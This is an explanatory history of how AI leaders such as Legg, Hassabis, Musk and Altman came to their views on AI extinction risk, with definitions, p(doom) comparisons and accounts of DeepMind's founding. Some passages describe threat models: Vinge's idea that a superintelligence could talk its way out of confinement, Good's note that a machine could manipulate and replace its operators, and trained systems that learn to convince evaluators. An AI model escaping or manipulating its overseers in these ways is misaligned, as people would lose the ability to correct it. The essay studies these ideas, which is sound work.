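# How AI leaders' views on AI risk were formed and how they changed

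## What the risk claims say and how a leader's view can be known

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Others in the field think the idea is wrong, or too remote to plan for. Both camps include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The dispute stayed mostly inside the field until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI laboratories (companies or divisions that train the most capable models) of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

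To trace how AI leaders' views on AI risk formed, readers need to know what each risk claim means and how far to trust the record of who believed what.

### The people

- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it.
- Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive.
- Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI.
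- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and runs it.
- Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, is its chief AGI scientist.
- Mustafa Suleyman, the third DeepMind founder, heads Microsoft AI.
- Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and left to co-found Safe Superintelligence.
- Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI.
- Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, chairs an international scientific report on AI safety.
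- Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, was Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs; he rejects the extinction argument.
- Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Satya Nadella (Microsoft) and Sundar Pichai (Google) run the large technology companies that pay for much of the work.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence*.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for many years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone.

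### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most arguments for such a risk from AI concern systems that do not exist yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field.

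These definitions are less precise than they seem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some of them when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of about seventy years between two events that are nearly the same.

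Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It can fail when developers reward the wrong thing. For example, training on human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators, but their answers were no more often correct. A system may also learn the wrong thing from good training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

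Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe and how lasting this has to be. Bengio and colleagues require that there be no clear path back to control. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if recovery is possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, distinguish "deviation" (some harm, easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable with great difficulty) and "strict" loss of control (maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction). An executive who warns about losing control could mean any of these.

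Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person does the harm, using AI as a tool. A terrorist might use it to design a pathogen, or a government might use it to entrench its rule. In February 2023, Altman warned in one sentence of both a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology. Measures against one risk can increase another. Zuckerberg argued in January 2025 that AI is safest when many people hold it. Wide access would address the fear of a single all-powerful owner, but it would also give more people the means of misuse, and it would do little about a system that no owner can control. Misuse and loss of control would overlap if someone deliberately instructed an AI to escape human control.

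Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents to rate the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent rated the argument about as likely right as wrong, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Faster progress adds to the risk because it leaves people less time to notice a misaligned system and fix it. Speed is the part of the argument that worries Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026.

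### Three parts of a view

A view on AI risk includes answers to at least three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon dangerous systems will arrive (a person's "timeline"), and what anyone should do about it. Someone can easily think a catastrophe is likely without expecting dangerous systems soon, or expect them soon without wanting to stop AI development, though people often assume these views go together.

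Across the field as a whole, the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%. The respondents were not all the same people, so this is weak evidence about how any individual's views changed. Respondents were also split on the best pace of progress. About 35% would have felt most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years, 38% with faster progress, and the rest with the current speed.

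Altman is a short example of the remedy changing while the judgement of danger holds. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In October 2025 an interviewer asked whether he still thought so, and he answered yes. A few months before that answer he had described OpenAI as, before anything else, a superintelligence research company. His ranking of the threat had not moved in ten years, and in the meantime he had gone from writing about the technology to leading an attempt to build it. (A one-word answer does not reveal whether the probability behind the ranking moved.)

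The third answer can change so easily because it depends on beliefs about other people as well as machines. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) presented the views of several executives in March 2025. Amodei feared that building too fast could make humanity lose control, and that building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. A person with both fears can speed up or slow down because he has changed his mind about China, without revising any estimate of the danger. Nadella expected the courts and the law to hold back powerful systems before they became a real problem. Pichai told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

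Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement over loss of control to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they could do so. Doubting any one of these is enough to make someone sceptical of the risk. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), repeated that judgement in September but pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

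Each camp also suspects the other of not knowing the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. These findings are compatible, and neither shows which camp is right.

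### Why two p(doom) figures are rarely comparable

P(doom) is a person's informal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Headlines often repeat these figures, usually without the question that produced them. The table compares several, drawing on a list of dated quotations kept by the campaign group ControlAI. For contrast, it also includes a much milder outcome from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026.

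| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | 5% to 50% | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | ControlAI |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Grace and colleagues |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | ControlAI |
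| Musk, March 2025 | 10% to 20% | Robots annihilating humanity | 5 to 10 years | ControlAI |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 (median) | 62% | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Before the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade | Axios |

No two rows share an outcome, a period and a condition. The condition is the easiest to miss. Legg's range assumes that human-level AI has arrived, whereas an unconditional estimate also has to allow for the chance that it never does. If catastrophe requires AGI, then

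$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{doom} \mid \text{AGI}).$$

Two people can give the same 10% chance of doom while disagreeing about how likely AGI is and how likely it is to lead to doom. One might give AGI a 50% chance this century, and doom a 20% chance if AGI comes. The other might be certain that AGI will come this century and give doom a 10% chance.

Estimates of AI risk depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and another for the probability that human *inability to control* AI causes it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but the median answer was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential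 risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how they were asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people at an event at Harvard University, on a question adapted from the one to which the AI researchers' median answer was 5%. The wording had changed a little, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

No one can check a p(doom) against results. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares it with forecasts of wars and elections. A forecaster's 17% is informative in those fields because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and roughly that share of them happened. There is no such track record for forecasts of human extinction. Hinton, whose own figure of 10% to 20% is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives these probabilities is making a wild guess.

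Comparing one person's estimates over time is somewhat more useful than comparing estimates across people, provided the question stays the same, but it often changes. In 2023, Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The change may reflect greater worry or only rounding.

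### Which evidence counts for most

A stated position is what a person said or signed on a given date, and it can differ from what the person privately believed. Hinton, for example, said in June 2024 that he put the existential risk above 50%, but did not give that number because other people thought the risk was lower. Few people disclose such a gap, so it usually has to be judged from the records that survive, and some kinds of record are more reliable than others.

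Private emails and sworn testimony rank highest as evidence. The writer of an email usually does not expect the public to read it, and its date is recorded. The emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are the main example. But people also write emails to recruit, flatter or win a negotiation, and lawyers choose which ones to put before a court. Testimony is a recollection by someone with a stake in the case. It still ranks this high because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution and opposing lawyers can confront the witness with documents.

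Dated essays and signed statements come next. They show what a person was willing to defend in public on a given date, in words the person wrote or agreed to. They are weaker evidence of sincerity, since investors, regulators and possible recruits also read them, and critics say the warnings serve the companies' interests. They may also commit the signer to very little. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the May 2023 statement, which said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or remedy, so people with quite different views could sign it.

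Interviews given at the time record what people said before they knew how things would turn out, and a good interviewer can press for what an essay leaves out. But the answers are less considered and depend on the question. Musk gave his 10% to 20% estimate in reply to a senator who had asked about killer robots. Quotation lists make these problems worse. ControlAI campaigns on AI risk and collects alarming remarks, so its list is useful for finding a statement and its date, but it doesn't show how typical the statement was and under-represents leaders who were never alarmed.

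Later recollections need more caution. People often change their minds over months, through conversations and results that nobody writes down. Asked years later when it happened, a speaker tends to name the scene that is easiest to remember, perhaps a dinner or a demonstration, and to give it more weight with each retelling. Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to recall how open the question once felt. Musk said in February 2025 that he had "always thought" AI would be an existential risk. In October 2014 he had said that, if he had to guess, AI was probably the biggest existential threat. He was already worried in 2014, but he expressed less certainty then than he later recalled.

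Biographies built on interviews rank last as evidence of what someone believed on a given date, although they are often the best guide to where to look for other evidence. A biographer can ask both sides of a quarrel the same question and compare their answers, but most of the material is still recollection, shaped by who agreed to talk and by the author's sense of a good story. An email reprinted in full is as good a source as the original, whereas a reconstructed conversation at a party is only as reliable as the memory of whoever described it. Several books repeating one guest's account do not add to the evidence.

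## The small circle that worried before 2012

The worry about AI risk that reached a mass audience in 2026 was already more than sixty years old. Until about 2012, only a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and self-taught theorists shared it. They read one another's essays, and most AI researchers ignored them. One of DeepMind's founders and some of its first investors came from this circle.

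### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made the paper famous goes like this:

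1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

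Good also needed an assumption about cost. Another computer pioneer, B. V. Bowden, had seen no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because people can already make more people by having children. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat quotes Good's reply that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Good (1962) had assumed much the same in an earlier version, where most of the expense lay in getting from the intelligence of a small lizard to that of a baby, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more.

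Step 4 is the weakest. The steps before it show that each generation of machines could improve on the last, but they don't show that the improvements stay large. Suppose the first redesign doubles a machine's ability, the next adds 50%, the next 25%, and so on. The total gain is then

$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}\left(1+2^{-n}\right)\approx 4.77.$$

These machines would improve forever without reaching five times their starting ability. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly, and whether they would is an engineering question that can't be settled from Good's definitions.

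Good mentions danger in the argument only in the proviso in step 5, and Barrat points out that later writers usually drop both the proviso and the opening sentence about survival. But Good had thought about the danger. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, collected early statements of the idea in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He quotes Good writing in 1959 that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good dismissed the idea of switching the machine off, since it could influence who its operators were and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

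(The 1959 paper also complicates the story of where the idea came from. Barrat links it to Good's assessment of the Perceptron, an early neural network, for IBM in 1960. By then Good had already published the core of it.)

Late in life Good changed his mind about the opening sentence. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person autobiography to go with an award, and in it he said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because he believed international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He cited no new discovery about machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant. It is good evidence by the standards set out earlier, because it is a dated text in Good's own words, with little audience to please.

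### Vinge, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the name "singularity" for the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

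Two of Vinge's other claims mattered more than the date. He thought human competitiveness made the event impossible to prevent, though people could still set the conditions in which it began. He also thought confinement would fail. A mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would have a year to think in about thirty seconds of their time. Over some years of its own time, it could devise "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Someone who believes both claims has few options other than influencing the first such machine's goals.

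The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought a more optimistic version to a much larger readership. He has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 there will be a "Singularity" in which people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with an essay by Amodei, notes that in 2010 Kurzweil rated his own past predictions 86% accurate and that some independent estimates were far lower.

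Much of the argument took place by email. According to Muehlhauser, the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues debated whether humans could understand posthuman minds at all (*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). Vinge took part, as did Yudkowsky, then a teenager.

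Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. He first wanted to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible, but later concluded that intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent. From then on he argued that a machine's designers had to get its goals right in advance, and that a future shaped by the wrong goals would contain almost nothing of value. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, an idea it credited to Good.

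The institute also ran the Singularity Summits, conferences that brought its small staff together with established scientists and wealthy investors. Speakers in 2007 included Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Peter Norvig, director of research at Google; and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal.

### Why most researchers stayed away

AI researchers had reasons to distrust this kind of talk. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funding agencies lost patience when this didn't happen, and by the late 1980s many researchers avoided the label "artificial intelligence". Anyone who made such predictions again risked damaging the field's recovering reputation.

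The forecasts were no better than in Simon's day. At one of the summits, Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, analysed predictions of when AI would arrive. He concluded, in the Uehiro Centre's *Singularity Summit*, that the answers in the literature were "as confident as they are contradictory". Yudkowsky's work also had a credibility problem, because as late as 2008 none of it had appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

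Legg wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), that its subject was "almost taboo" among researchers, who assured the public that the smartest computer in the world was perhaps as clever as an ant. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on safe and beneficial AI.

### Shane Legg's view

Legg has said that he formed his expectations around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He said so more than twenty years later, but the thesis gives the recollection some support, because it uses an estimate of the brain's computing power that Legg credited to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The human cortex has about $10^{14}$ synapses (connections between neurons), and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives

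$$10^{14} \times 10^{2} = 10^{16}$$

operations a second. The fastest computer of 2008 managed $10^{15}$, and Legg expected machines ten times faster within a few years. Even if the estimate was a hundred times too low, he reckoned, a powerful enough computer was only ten years away.

Legg thought that building an intelligent machine would take more than fast hardware. He considered three approaches: scaling down mathematical theories of intelligence, simulating the brain, and evolving intelligence artificially. He couldn't say how likely any of them was to work. He took the subject seriously because nobody could show that all three would fail, and because he thought the consequences were so large that even a small probability deserved preparation.

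Most of the thesis is mathematics, and the worry in its last chapter follows from the mathematics more closely than readers might expect. Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined a theoretical agent that learns to behave optimally wherever any general agent can, given unlimited computing power. Legg turned the theory into a measure of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

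Here $\pi$ is the agent and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward it can expect in an environment $\mu$. The sum covers a very broad set $E$ of possible environments. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The formula defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Singularity Institute later borrowed this definition for MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

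The formula does not depend on whether the goals are good. A machine with a very high score could achieve a vast range of goals almost anywhere, and Legg concluded that it would have close to absolute power, for good or ill. He quoted Good's argument in the usual shortened form, without the proviso about docility, but he gave his own warning that people had to prepare before such machines seemed imminent, because by then it would be too late to think the issues through.

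In June 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg answered written questions for LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started. Assuming no war or disaster halted progress, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His range for human extinction in the table above comes from the same answers, though he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even so, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

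Legg was less sure about Good's intelligence explosion. He expected the human team behind the first human-level system to scale it up, and the machine to improve itself only after that. He thought this self-improvement could be very fast, or impossible because of strongly diminishing returns. So a person could reject step 4 of Good's argument and still put AI at the top of the list.

In December 2011 he wrote that his forecast was once again unchanged. It was a skewed distribution with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He had kept the same date through the years when the field thought it absurd, which is some evidence that he didn't adopt it to promote his company.

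### Thiel's money for DeepMind

Demis Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a games designer before he became a neuroscientist. He met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Hassabis's biographer. This is a third-hand account of a meeting some seventeen years earlier, but it fits what Legg was doing at the time. As a researcher at University College London, he gave a public talk on his thesis, and the outline in Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence* ends with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

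Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors would fund a company whose stated purpose was to build AGI, but Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, might. Legg had listed him among the speakers at the 2007 conference. At the 2010 summit, Hassabis spoke about how neuroscience could help to build AGI, and he went to a party at Thiel's house.

According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Business Insider, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so at the party he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but very different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so if he remembered correctly, the encounter was much less accidental than the party setting suggests.

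Thiel's funding doesn't show that he feared AI. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong, Mallaby says Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found "too mainstream" a bizarre reason, given how few people took AGI seriously in 2012. By then Hassabis was looking for other backers, and he met Musk the same year.

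### Jaan Tallinn's conversion

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer on the team that created Skype, had money to spend when he began reading about AI risk. He told Edge that he sold his shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005, then gradually left. By his own later account, he came across Yudkowsky's essays a few years after the sale, wrote to him, and met him in California for a long conversation.

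Tallinn then began donating to the Singularity Institute. He also invested in DeepMind, and in 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The story of one essay and one meeting may have been simplified in retelling. His donations are stronger evidence of his concern because he had little to gain from them. The institute sold nothing, and being associated with it did little for anyone's reputation at the time.

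### Why some readers warned and others built

The founding texts supported both responses. Good wanted the machine built early and kept under control. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but that humanity should hurry towards them anyway, because a culture that stops growing will eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it can't handle. A reader who agrees with Vinge that nobody can prevent superintelligence has no reason to abstain from building it, and the remaining questions are who builds it first and how careful they are.

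Legg agreed with the Singularity Institute about the danger but disagreed about how to address it. In a 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces in part, he wrote that the institute believed only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design could be safe. He thought that betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail. He proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team was making good progress, the effort would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

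The underlying disagreement was about what anyone can know in advance. Legg said in 2011 that researchers didn't yet agree on what intelligence was, or on how a human-level system would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. On that view, people learn how to make AGI safe by getting closer to building it. The institute answered that a team that waits for a working system may have no time left to make it safe. Legg had made a similar point in his thesis, where he warned against waiting until intelligent machines seemed close.

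His plan also assumes that the leading team can stop to work on safety without losing its lead, which is only true if no competitor is close behind. Legg saw this problem too. He wrote in 2011 that awareness of the risk was too low, but that if the mainstream began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. One reader of the 2009 post compared its reasoning to the case for gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to learn how to defend against it. The comparison is fair up to a point, because in both cases the work brings the hazard closer, even though the people may be sincere and the knowledge they gain may be real.

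## Private meetings around DeepMind and Elon Musk, 2012 to 2017

Hassabis still needed investors in 2012, and his search brought the argument about AI risk to people with far more money and influence than most readers of Yudkowsky's essays. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis then met Musk at a conference held by Thiel's investment fund. By the end of 2015, Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, and, by his own account, warned a US president about AI.

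Nearly all of this happened in private. The accounts come mostly from Musk, Hassabis and a few guests, who usually spoke years later. Some of the dates conflict in ways that change the account of what happened.

### The lunch at SpaceX

After the conference, Hassabis visited the SpaceX rocket factory and had lunch with Musk in the canteen, where Musk explained why he wanted to settle Mars. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from a biography of Musk, gives his reason as preserving human consciousness in case of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Metz and colleagues mention overpopulation and other dangers. In both versions Hassabis replied that AI was a threat too. Metz and colleagues add that he said the Mars plan would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them.

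The reply exposes a gap in Musk's plan, because a second planet protects people only from disasters that stay on the first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that local disasters have a 10% chance of wiping out the people on each planet, independently, and that hostile machines have a 10% chance of wiping out people everywhere. If everyone lives on Earth, the total risk of extinction is

$$1-(0.9\times0.9)=19\%.$$

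If people live on both planets, it is

$$0.1+0.9\times(0.1)^2=10.9\%.$$

Settling Mars removes almost all of the local risk and none of the risk from machines.

According to Isaacson, Musk said nothing for almost a minute and then decided that Hassabis might be right. He invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Metz and colleagues say he broke his own informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. If these accounts are accurate, Musk learned of the danger in his forties from Hassabis, who was building the technology. That would contradict his 2025 claim that he had "always thought" AI was an existential risk.

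Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit, so Musk is not the only source for the story. But Hassabis was raising money at the time, and he had spent a year preparing his approach to Thiel. His warning was also a good sales pitch, because it made DeepMind matter to the success of SpaceX, though he could have been sincere as well. In a profile of Hassabis by the private bank LGT, the conversation sounds more like a contest, with each man arguing that his own project was the most important in the world.

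### Google buys DeepMind

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade. Xataka On's *Larry Page Once Considered Giving Elon Musk His Fortune to Colonize Mars* reprints Page's remark that Musk would email to say he had nowhere to sleep that night and ask to come over. Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after the lunch. Musk may therefore have helped bring about the sale he later tried to prevent, although Metz and colleagues trace Page's interest to a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari games.

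Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In late 2012, Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services to technology companies. DeepMind soon dropped out of the bidding, and Google won with a bid of $44 million for the three of them. Hassabis concluded that a small company could not compete with companies like Google for researchers and that he had to sell DeepMind.

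He and his co-founders set two conditions. The buyer could not put DeepMind's technology to military use, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Google accepted and offered $650 million. Metz and colleagues report that Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger personal payout but refused the conditions. The founders may have had other reasons to prefer Google, but turning down money is better evidence that they cared about the conditions than anything they said. They saw no conflict between worrying about AGI and building it. Suleyman said the goal was to reduce the downsides, not to pause development.

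Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, the investor Luke Nosek, tried to raise money for a competing offer. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in a closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

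Hassabis had warned Musk about machines that nobody controls, but on the call Musk was worried about machines that Page controls. The second worry follows from the first if Page would have left out safeguards that another owner would have insisted on. But someone who simply wanted DeepMind for himself could have made the same objection. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, the company's lead lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman was kinder in 2023, when he called Musk a jerk but said he thought Musk really did care about what would happen to humanity. Musk was attacking OpenAI at the time, so Altman had little reason to flatter him.

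### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk kept raising the dangers of AI during his stays at Page's house, and Page kept dismissing them. Their best-known argument took place at a birthday party for Musk in Napa Valley. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, gives the best account, because he was there. Max Tegmark is a physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, with Tallinn and others. He describes a long debate after cocktails, with a growing circle of listeners. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist", by which he meant treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. (The usual spelling is "speciesist", a word that philosophers use for people who favour their own species without good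 reason.)

Musk has told the story many times. Futurism reported the version he gave Fox News in April 2023. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) and Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* covered his testimony in the OpenAI trial.

| Account | Time and place | Page's reported view |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015, Napa Valley | Digital life is the desirable next step in evolution, and the outcome is almost certain to be good if people leave digital minds free |
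| Musk on Fox News, April 2023 (Futurism) | No date, Page's house in Palo Alto | He wanted "a digital god" as soon as possible |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | 2013, Napa Valley | Machines that surpass people are the next stage of evolution, and Musk's attachment to human consciousness is sentimental nonsense |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | July 2015, Napa Valley | People will merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources until the best wins |
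| Musk in court, April 2026 (Roytburg, Dawn) | 2015 | Human extinction would be fine so long as AI survived |

The evidence favours 2015 as the year of the quarrel. Tegmark gave an exact day only two years afterwards, long before anyone went to court over OpenAI. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two guests, also date it to 2015, as did Musk in his testimony. Musk and Page argued about AI so often that they may have quarrelled earlier too, but Isaacson describes the same kind of party and the same insult, so he probably has the date wrong.

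If the party was in July 2015, Page's insult can't be where Musk's worry about AI came from. By then Musk had already invested in DeepMind, tried to block its sale, publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met President Obama. Isaacson puts the party earlier and gives Page's attitude there as the reason Musk was dismayed to learn that Google wanted DeepMind. The insult could still have pushed Musk to act. He dined with Altman a few weeks after the party, and he told the court that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". That gives Altman too little credit, since Altman had written about the threat from superhuman machines in February 2015.

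Page has neither confirmed nor denied Musk's account in public, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?* Musk is the only source for the most shocking line, that extinction would be fine. Tegmark heard Page predict a good outcome, which is different from being content with a terrible one. Musk reported the line eleven years later, in a lawsuit where it helped his case. He testified under oath and was cross-examined, but Page did not take part. Courthouse News noted that Musk spoke in a monotone for most of his testimony and became most animated when he described these conversations. That suggests they matter to him, but it doesn't show that he remembers the words correctly.

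Musk's explanation of how his friendship with Page ended also has less to do with philosophy than the party story suggests. He testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google to OpenAI. In Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, he says that Page "felt betrayed" by the hire, and that he wouldn't have needed to create a counterweight to Google if Page had taken safety more seriously.

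### The case for Page's view

A defender of Page would argue that most people value human life for its thoughts, feelings and relationships rather than for what it is made of. On this view, if a machine could have the same inner life, giving it less weight because of its material would be a prejudice. In Isaacson's account, Page made roughly this argument when he asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable.

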